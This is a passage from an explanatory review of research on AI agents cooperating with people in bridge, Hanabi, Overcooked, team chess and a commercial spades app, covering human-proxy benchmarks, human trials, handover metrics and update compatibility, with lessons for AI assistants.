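Generating the games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours, and Hu, Wu and colleagues describe the need for so much human data as the method's main limitation. Developers may have few records of people doing the task they care about. Writing conventions directly into an agent takes fewer resources. Fukushima and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Bredell and colleagues that does this by adding human-style conventions to the agent's set of possible actions, but it works only for conventions that somebody has already described.

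### Improving a bridge bidder without losing its partner

In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) tried to improve a bidder while keeping it compatible with the partner it had learned from. That partner was WBridge5, the champion program from the earlier bidding contests, using Standard American Yellow Card, a simple bidding system for casual partnerships. A network trained on a million of WBridge5's deals predicted the program's calls with 93.9% accuracy.

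To improve on this network, they had it search before each call. The program considered up to four calls that the network thought likely. It dealt the unseen cards at random, keeping the deals that fitted the bidding so far, and simulated the rest of the auction for each call. A solver that could see all four hands then scored the final contract. The program adjusted the network's probabilities according to the results:

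new probability of call a ∝ old probability × exp(V(a) / (t√R))

V(a) is the total score of call a over R simulations. A larger t makes the change smaller, so the bidding system shifts gradually instead of being replaced. The network then learned to imitate the adjusted choices, and the cycle repeated. The formula resembles piKL's, but the old probabilities come from the latest network rather than the original player, so small changes can add up over repeated cycles.

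Lockhart and colleagues therefore ran two versions that differed in how the simulated partner bid. In the compatible version, the partner always followed the original imitation of WBridge5. If the agent gave a bid a new meaning, this partner misunderstood it and the simulated score fell. In the partnership version, the partner used the agent's latest policy, so both could change together.

They tested each agent on 10,000 deals. In one test, the agent partnered WBridge5, and they compared its results with those of another copy of WBridge5 in the same seat. In the other, the agent partnered a copy of itself against two copies of WBridge5. The table shows the average gain in International Match Points per deal, with standard errors between 0.04 and 0.07.

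| Agent | As WBridge5's partner | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of WBridge5 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Compatible version | +0.28 | +0.36 |
| Compatible version, also searching during play | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Partnership version | +0.11 | +0.57 |
| Partnership version, also searching during play | +0.12 | +0.85 |

The agent that played best with a copy of itself gained 0.85 points, but only 0.12 when it played with WBridge5. The compatible agent scored about 0.3 points lower with its own copy but was a much better partner for WBridge5. Even the partnership version stayed compatible with WBridge5, unlike the Hanabi agents that trained from scratch. Lockhart and colleagues attribute this to where it started and how gradually it changed.

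The agents might have been exploiting weaknesses in WBridge5's defence. As a partial check, Lockhart and colleagues looked at the roughly 20% of deals in which one side never bid. The best gains on those deals were smaller but still positive, at 0.24 in the compatible test and 0.37 in the partnership test.

One of the paper's authors, an expert player, also bid 32 deals with both WBridge5 and the compatible agent as partners. The agent did better by 0.97 points per deal, but the standard error was 0.76, so the difference could easily be luck. The expert reported that the agent followed the agreed system and tended to choose simple, direct auctions, which are harder to misunderstand.

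Four years later, *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) still described this work as the benchmark for bidding programs. The method mainly requires a large set of deals in which everyone uses the same conventions. If the deals mixed bidding systems, the network would have a partner who answers the same bid in several incompatible ways. The tests covered only the bidding and left out the duty of disclosure.

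### Comparing the methods with the same partners

The scores so far come from different games and different partners. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Dizdarević and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests Hanabi agents with the same human proxies. They built the proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live, whose players follow a published set of conventions.

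Cloning alone produced unreliable players. The two-player clones lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 11% and 18% of games with their own copies. Dizdarević and colleagues trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the clone. If θ stands for the network's settings, training minimises:

(1 − λ) L<sub>RL</sub>(θ) + λ D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>clone</sub> ‖ π<sub>θ</sub>)

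L<sub>RL</sub> is the usual self-play loss, which falls as the agent learns to score more. Unlike in piKL, the clone comes first in the KL term, so the penalty is greatest when the agent almost rules out a move that people often make. The two-player proxies used λ values of 0.3 and 0.2. They averaged 22.55 and 22.97 when playing with copies of themselves and scored zero in at most one game in a thousand.

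The penalty was essential. Without it, a three-player agent that started from the same clone averaged 6.93 with two proxies. The clone was a poor player, averaging 7.19 with copies of itself, but it reached 18.92 with two proxies because it shared their conventions.

To stop developers from fitting their agents to the proxies, Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server. Each registered entry gets one run of 1,000 games. Developers may use 1,858 two-player human games, of which 1,000 are meant for training and the rest for checking progress. The initial two-player results, from June 2025, were:

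| Agent | Human data used | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to cloned play | Open games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | Open games | 12.76 | 15 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | Written description | 9.91 | 0 |
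| DeepSeek-R1, told only the state of the game | None | 5.43 | 0 |
| Cloning alone | Open games | 2.12 | 0 |
| Human proxies, for comparison | Full collection | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief learning came within two points of the proxies without using any human games, but human data can still be useful. A best response to a clone of the full collection averaged 22.59, compared with 19.41 for one based on the small sample of open games. The higher-scoring agent had the advantage of learning from the same games as the proxies, but the comparison suggests that the other agent's main problem was its small sample.

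Other-Play's median of 19 is far above its mean of 13.91. Its games usually went fairly well or ended in zero, as one would expect with a partner who shares some conventions and badly misreads others. The challenge uses strict scoring, so each zero lowers the mean sharply.

These results reflect the particular programs tested as well as the methods used to train them. Dizdarević and colleagues used an off-belief agent already trained in the original research, and they trained only one self-play agent and one fictitious co-play agent, the latter with 144 partners from 36 training runs. An agent from another run might score quite differently. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games. Much stronger language models have appeared since its release in early 2025, so its score is a poor guide to what language models can do now.

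The order also changed with three players. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 14.62 when given the written conventions and 14.38 without them, followed by self-play with a KL penalty at 14.03. Best response to cloned play fell to 11.89. Off-belief learning was not tested because no trained three-player agent was available.

The challenge also has an optional test of how well an agent predicts people's moves. Among the two-player entries, the agent cloned from the open games predicted best but was the worst partner. It typically gave the move the person chose a probability of about 42%. The off-belief agent gave that move about 26%, and the best response to cloned play gave it about 0.002% yet scored 19.41 with the proxies. An agent evidently doesn't have to play like a person to work well with a human proxy, and predicting most moves correctly is not enough if the remaining mistakes lose the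 game.

### What human proxies cannot show

An agent's score with a human proxy depends on the proxy. Level 4 of off-belief learning averaged 16.76 with the clone of Board Game Arena players in the earlier table, but 21.04 with the proxies from hanab.live. The clone and the proxies learned from different players, and only the hanab.live proxies were trained further to make them reliable, so neither score is a general measure of how well it plays with people.

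The hanab.live games also come from a strong and unusually well-organised group of players. Those games averaged 23.09 points, compared with 15.88 for the Board Game Arena games. Many casual players have never learned a convention system, so an agent that plays well with the proxies may confuse them.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways whether the proxies play like the people in the records. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the human move in 63% of new positions, slightly less often than the clones they started from. One proxy gave hints on 45% of the turns when it could and the other on 48%, compared with 47% for people. Both knew roughly as much as people did about the cards they played. The proxies could match people on these averages and still give different hints, or give them for different reasons.

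Rare conventions are the most likely to be lost when agents are trained to copy human play. Fukushima and Puphal found that such agents kept the conventions that people share with off-belief agents but lost those that only people use, such as the finesse. If the challenge's proxies have the same gap, an agent that can't understand a finesse would lose few points when playing with them, but would fail to respond correctly to a person who relied on one.

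A proxy can adapt its play to events in the current game, but it doesn't learn from one game to the next. A person who misreads an agent's hint may work out what it meant and do better next time, or may stop trusting the agent's hints. The proxy also has no opinion of the agent as a partner. Dizdarević and colleagues accept that the proxies still need testing with real players, by comparing how people play with them and with one another.

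## What happens when people play with AI partners

To learn how people adapt to an AI partner and what they think of it, researchers have to have people play with one. Most of these studies have used *Overcooked* or Hanabi.

### Agents trained on human play

In Carroll and colleagues' version of *Overcooked*, two cooks earn 20 points for each three-onion soup they cook and deliver. The researchers recruited 60 people online and gave each of them one AI partner for all five kitchens. The partner had trained by self-play, with a population of other learning agents, or with a model that imitated human players. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead over each of the others was statistically significant.

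That lead was smaller than in the tests with a human proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In one cramped kitchen, the agents without human data always delivered soup by the same route, even if someone was standing in the way, and people learned to stand elsewhere. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents acted as if everyone would go round in one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. The proxy could not learn to adjust like this, so these agents scored better with people than the simulations had suggested.

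Hu, Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Hanabi. Their agent, piKL3, described in the previous section, avoids moves people seldom make and searches ahead during play. They recruited 56 testers, from newcomers to experts. Each played one game with piKL3, one with a plain best response to cloned human play, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The website hid everyone's identity and turned off chat, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal that they were AI. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

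| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

(The other two testers were newcomers, who scored zero with everyone except piKL3, with which they averaged 10.)

Experts played very well with one another but were poor partners for beginners. Hu, Wu and colleagues point out that experts have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, so they can easily understand each other's moves. A beginner who has never heard of a finesse can't respond to one, and the expert may not realise this until the team has lost a life. The agents had learned from a website with many ordinary players, which may have made them better suited to playing with such people.

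Hu, Wu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 was a better partner than the experts for a mixed group, but the evidence is fairly weak. The difference of 2.64 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the two averages are treated as independent, so luck could easily account for it. With expert partners, the experts outscored the plain best response by 6.21 points, which is about 2.5 standard errors.

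The first trial did not show which agent was the better partner, so a second one had experts alternate between them for up to 20 games. This time the experts knew which agent they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the plain best response, and reached the perfect score of 25 in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the best response. Differences this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time for the average and 6% for perfect games, so the result favours piKL3 but is not conclusive. Both averages are well above what the expert testers scored in a single game. Experts may have improved by learning how each agent played, though they also had the advantage of knowing that their partner was an agent.

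### Higher scores do not always win people over

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) measured both the teams' scores and what people thought of their AI partners. Twenty-nine adults each played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program whose written rules include common human conventions, without knowing which was which. At the time, Other-Play was the strongest learned agent at playing with unfamiliar partners. In earlier trials with people, it had averaged 15.8 points, compared with about 15 for rule-based agents.

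Participants' scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but their preferences did. When they compared the agents directly, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, felt they understood it better and thought it understood them better. They also rated it more reliable and the better Hanabi player.

Three participants reached 24 points with Other-Play in at least one game. Their totals over three games were:

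| Participant | With Other-Play | With SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

All three gave the strongest possible answer in favour of playing with SmartBot.

Novices rated the two agents about equally after each game, while experienced players rated Other-Play much lower. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with an unpredictable partner. One participant complained that Other-Play ignored hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Participants were split on which agent took more mental effort. Their comments suggest that some found Other-Play undemanding because they had stopped trying to cooperate with it. Designers could therefore mistake a low effort rating for a sign of success.

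Twenty-nine people are too few to establish that the two agents score equally well. The evidence for the preference is much stronger, but it covers only two programs, so it does not show that people dislike learned agents in general. The same group tested the broader question with 241 people in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each person played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a set of eight, and then rated them on qualities such as trust and predictability. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings.

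This time, however, SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings. The paper treats this as broadly in line with the earlier trial, but the earlier participants had clearly preferred SmartBot. The results may differ because most of the first group were experienced players, while the second group came mainly from a general pool of research volunteers, who may have reacted more like the novices of 2021.

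Participants in the larger trial earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score, so they had good reason to care about it, but the score only weakly predicted how they rated the agents. The correlation was 0.35, so the score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Excluding an agent that moved at random, which everyone disliked, lowered the correlation to 0.20 and the share to 4%. Without the random agent, an agent's average score with other kinds of AI agent (its cross-play score) had no significant relation to its ratings, so developers who choose an agent by its cross-play score could choose one that people don't like.

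Obvious mistakes seem to matter more than their number would suggest. Participants could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. Of the plays they marked, 43% involved a card that the agent had enough information to know was unplayable. Of the discards they marked, 13% involved a card that the agent could have known was playable. The paper estimates that an agent's rating would fall by 9 points out of 35 if it made such discards in one more move out of every hundred. This estimate needs some caution because it rests on the averages of seven agents, none of which discarded a known playable card in more than about one move in 200.

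A developer could block these moves with a simple filter, as Siu and colleagues suggested in 2021. A filter would be harder to justify for moves that only look wrong. The larger study mentions Move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that commentators first took for an error. Such a move does no harm to trust when the agent is an opponent, but a human partner who mistakes it for a blunder may stop relying on the agent. The study suggests training agents to avoid such moves or explaining them to people beforehand.

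Researchers have begun to measure perceived cooperation in its own right. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played six rounds of Hanabi, two with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. The researchers used their answers, along with those from two other studies, to develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems and how much the person and the machine feel like a team. The AI partners in all these Hanabi trials were programs built for the game. How people would rate a current language model as a partner is still an open question.

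### Robot partners in a public spades app

Developers of commercial card games had to deal with visible mistakes early because their customers complain. In AI Factory Spades, a mobile game, programs play both the user's partner and the opponents. *Integrating Monte Carlo Tree Search with Knowledge-Based Methods to Create Engaging Play* reports more than 2.5 million downloads. The programs choose moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many ways the hand might continue. On its own, this method made plays that people would see as blunders, so the developers added written knowledge of the game to make them much rarer. Blunders matter most when the partner makes them, because they lose the user points.

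The program's style also differed significantly from that of its users, according to *Combining Gameplay Data with Monte Carlo Tree Search to Emulate Human Play*, which draws on 27,592 games. The follow-up, *Emulating Human Play in a Leading Mobile Card Game* (2019), trained a neural network that predicted people's moves correctly 67.8% of the time, and used such predictions to bias the search towards human play. Hu, Wu and colleagues later used a similar method, human-regularised search, in Hanabi. A partner can more easily guess what a familiar-looking play means, though playing more like a person doesn't guarantee playing better.

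Users can also be wrong about what counts as a mistake. AI Factory's *Credible Analysis of Beta Tester Reports* explains how the developers check complaints about bad plays. Anyone who can see all four hands can easily tell which card would have won, but the program had to choose without seeing them, so its play has to be judged against all the cards the other players might have held. The program's simulations also start from random deals, so it may choose differently in the same position. The developers replay the position many times to see whether the program makes the reported play rarely or regularly.

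Complaints about an AI assistant are hard to investigate for the same two reasons. A bad result doesn't prove that the assistant made a bad decision given what it knew, and the fault may remain even if one rerun goes well. In *Player Preference and Style in a Leading Mobile Card Game*, Cowling, Devlin and colleagues write that developers often misjudge before release how players will cope with a game, and recommend using data from real games to make corrections after release.

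### When a person makes up for the agent

Suppose someone working alone in an *Overcooked* kitchen can deliver five soups. If an agent joins them and stands idle, the team still delivers five. A different pair who share the work badly might also deliver five. Judging these teams by score alone would miss the difference and credit the idle agent with the person's work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is Helping Whom?* that people who compensate for an agent can hide its faults.

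They propose to measure how much the partners depend on each other. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before a player can take it, and effects, which become true afterwards. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the first makes possible the second:

effects of the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's action

If one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up, the first action has supplied what the second needed. Biswas and colleagues count such a handover as constructive only if it meets two further conditions. The object has to end up contributing to the goal, such as a delivered soup. And the giver must not get it back unchanged, nor can the receiver take something they had already held in the same state, so passing an onion back and forth doesn't raise the count.

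Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. The students played with four kinds of agent, trained with fictitious co-play, COLE, MEP and HSP. Li, Zhang and colleagues designed COLE for partners who are hard to work with. MEP and HSP also train with a varied pool of partners. In one kitchen, a wall meant that neither player could make soup alone. In the other, either player could, but passing onions across a central counter saved walking.

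| Agent | Score, help optional | Constructive handovers | Score, help necessary | Constructive handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

In the kitchen with the wall, where the players needed each other, teams with more constructive handovers scored higher, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation was only 0.19 in the kitchen where players could manage alone. The agents there also failed to take up 70% to 98% of the handovers that people started, compared with 37% to 41% in the kitchen with the wall.

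Partners with a low count may still be playing quite well, for example if two cooks each make their own soup. The measure also treats any onion left on a counter as the possible start of a handover, even if the person only wanted to put it down. A test with a scripted partner avoids this problem because the script only passed onions across. The agents ignored at least three quarters of these onions. The fictitious co-play and HSP agents plainly failed to adapt, ignoring all of them and delivering no soup, although they only had to pick up the onions in front of them.

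The measure can also distinguish between agents with the same score. When paired with copies of themselves in the open kitchen, the COLE and HSP agents both scored 120, but COLE's pairs made 10.2 constructive handovers and HSP's made only 1.8.

In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive handovers to the training of three kinds of agent:

training reward = task reward + 0.3 × reward for constructive handovers

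The agents made more handovers, and their task scores stayed about the same. That is encouraging, but the extra handovers may be of little use if they don't raise the score. The better test would be whether people find these agents easier to work with.

For an AI assistant in an office, a simple first step would be to record how well people do the job without it. If a team finishes a report no faster with the assistant than without it, and someone has rewritten half of the assistant's text, a record of those corrections would show that the assistant contributed nothing, which would not be clear from the finished report alone.

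### A weaker chess engine as a better teammate

A strong agent can also do harm by leaving its partner in a position that only a strong player could handle. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this in team chess, which has no hidden cards but still requires partners to play in compatible ways. Each side had a strong engine and a weak partner. In the tag-team version, a coin toss before every move decided which of the two would make it, and they could not consult. In the hand-and-brain version, the strong engine named a type of piece and the weak partner chose the move.

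The weak partners were copies of Maia, an engine that imitates human players, rather than actual people. They were set to about the 20th percentile on a popular chess website. The opposing team paired the same weak partner with Leela, a superhuman engine. Hamade and colleagues then designed engines that accounted for the partner's likely moves. One looked a couple of moves ahead and averaged over who might make them. It scored 66% in the tag-team games, counting a draw as half a win, but 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Another scored 60% in hand and brain and 0.5% in ordinary chess.

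Using a weaker engine is not enough. When Hamade and colleagues put Maia itself in the senior seat, its teams lost to Leela's teams. The compatible engines won because they allowed for the weak players' mistakes on both sides.

Some of the advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team rather than from helping a partner. In hand and brain, the most successful engine caused its own partner to play slightly worse moves than it would have chosen alone, but made up for this by drawing errors from the opponents. This result would have little relevance to an assistant with no opponent to trick.

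Compatibility also depended on the kind of partner. The look-ahead engine kept a small advantage when it used a general model of players at the right level and its partner imitated a particular person, with a median score of 53.3% over 23 such partners. But engines designed for Maia lost when the weak partner was a simplified version of the engine Stockfish that played as well as Maia in a quite different style. An assistant tuned for beginners may therefore suit only those who make the expected kinds of mistake. Hamade and colleagues leave tests with human chess players to future work.

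The same idea applies to a coding assistant whose user will have to maintain the program. A clever solution the user can't follow may be worse for the pair than a plain one the user can extend without help.

### Carrying the lessons to other AI teammates

The high ratings of off-belief agents give some support to a cautious rule: take messages at face value until there is a reason to read more into them. The agents differ in other ways too, so the trial doesn't prove that this caution is what people liked. But the costs of guessing wrong are easy to work out. Suppose that an agent drafts an email to a client and its user replies "fine". This may mean "send it" or only "the wording is fine". Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is right, G the benefit of doing the right thing, L the loss from doing the wrong thing, and c the cost of asking. Guessing is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average,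 and asking is worth G − c if the answer is clear. The agent should ask when:

(1 − p)(G + L) > c

If sending the email correctly saves 10 minutes, sending it by mistake wastes two hours, and asking takes two minutes, the agent should ask unless it is at least 98.5% sure the user wants it sent. If a mistake wastes only five minutes, 87% is enough. Once the user has said "fine" several times and meant "send it" each time, the agent can be more confident of the meaning and stop asking. An agent that always asked would repeat the error of the language models that took the safe option in all ten rounds of the Cat and Dog game.

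Agents and users can learn to coordinate sooner if someone states the convention. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes Hanabi agents trained to follow plain-language instructions, which produced two strategies common among people. People coordinated much better with the agents when they knew the instruction. Bridge players must explain their conventions to their opponents, but here the partner needs the explanation. For example, an email agent could tell its user that it treats "fine" as permission to send a message but never to delete one.

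The description of an agent has to match what the agent does, but some language models had no consistent code in the Cat and Dog game. Developers can check an agent by giving it the same request many times and comparing its behaviour with the description.

A convention people have learned can also break when the developer releases a new version of the AI. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) studies this problem in systems that give advice a person may accept or overrule. It defines an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. For example, an old version is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned which 20 to check. The new version is right in 90, but it fails in 8 of the 80 cases the user no longer checks.

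| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 80 cases the user trusts | 0 | 8 |
| Errors in the 20 cases the user checks | 20 | 2 |
| Total errors by the system | 20 | 10 |
| Errors left if the user catches everything they check | 0 | 8 |

The compatibility of this update is 72/80, or 90%. The system makes half as many errors as before, but the team now makes eight where it used to make none. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates, and they proposed adding a penalty for errors on cases the old version handled correctly.

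That penalty can reduce accuracy, much as compatibility made Lockhart and colleagues' bridge program somewhat weaker when partnered with a copy of itself. Their training method suggests another approach, in which the developer keeps a model of how people work with the old version and trains the new version with that model as its partner, so that a change of meaning lowers the score in training. The chess results suggest that this could be useless if the model is wrong about people's style. Some changes are worth making even if they surprise people, such as correcting unsafe behaviour. The developer should then tell users which cases have changed, since a general announcement that the new version is more accurate may lead them to check it less.

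Tests with people need to measure more than the score. A trial could include beginners and experts, since the two groups reacted so differently in Hanabi, and run over several sessions, since people change how they play once they know a partner. It could separately record what the team achieved, what the person thought of the agent, and how much of the work each did. Simulated people are still useful for ruling out bad designs without the effort of a trial.

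### If people and assistants can simply talk

Hanabi players can't explain their hints, but an AI assistant and its user can ask each other what they meant. This is a serious objection to applying lessons from card games to assistants. Hu, Wu and colleagues turned off chat, and many of the failures in these trials would disappear if the players could say one sentence to each other. It would therefore be wrong to expect assistants to fail as often as self-play agents do with strangers.

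Communication is easy only while both partners are present and have time for it. An agent that works through the night can't wait for an answer at every step. Hamade and colleagues compare their tag-team games to a self-driving car that may have to hand over control with little warning. In such cases c, the cost of asking in the formula above, is high again, and the partners have to rely on what they agreed beforehand.

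People also have to know that there is something to ask about. In the update example, the user has no reason to question the eight cases the system used to get right. Someone who has always taken "fine" to mean "send it" may not think of this as a convention. And a user who finds it quicker to correct an assistant's work than to explain the problem may never mention it. So stable updates, tests with people and a record of who did the work remain necessary even when partners can talk freely. Language models that could discuss a maze as much as they liked still often did worse in pairs than alone.

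The advice to rely on literal meaning changes most. Ordinary language is full of conventions, and an assistant that answered "yes" to "can you open the file?" and did nothing would be useless. It should follow conventions that nearly everyone shares, as SmartBot did in Hanabi. It can ask when a reading depends on habits this user may not have and a mistake would be serious.
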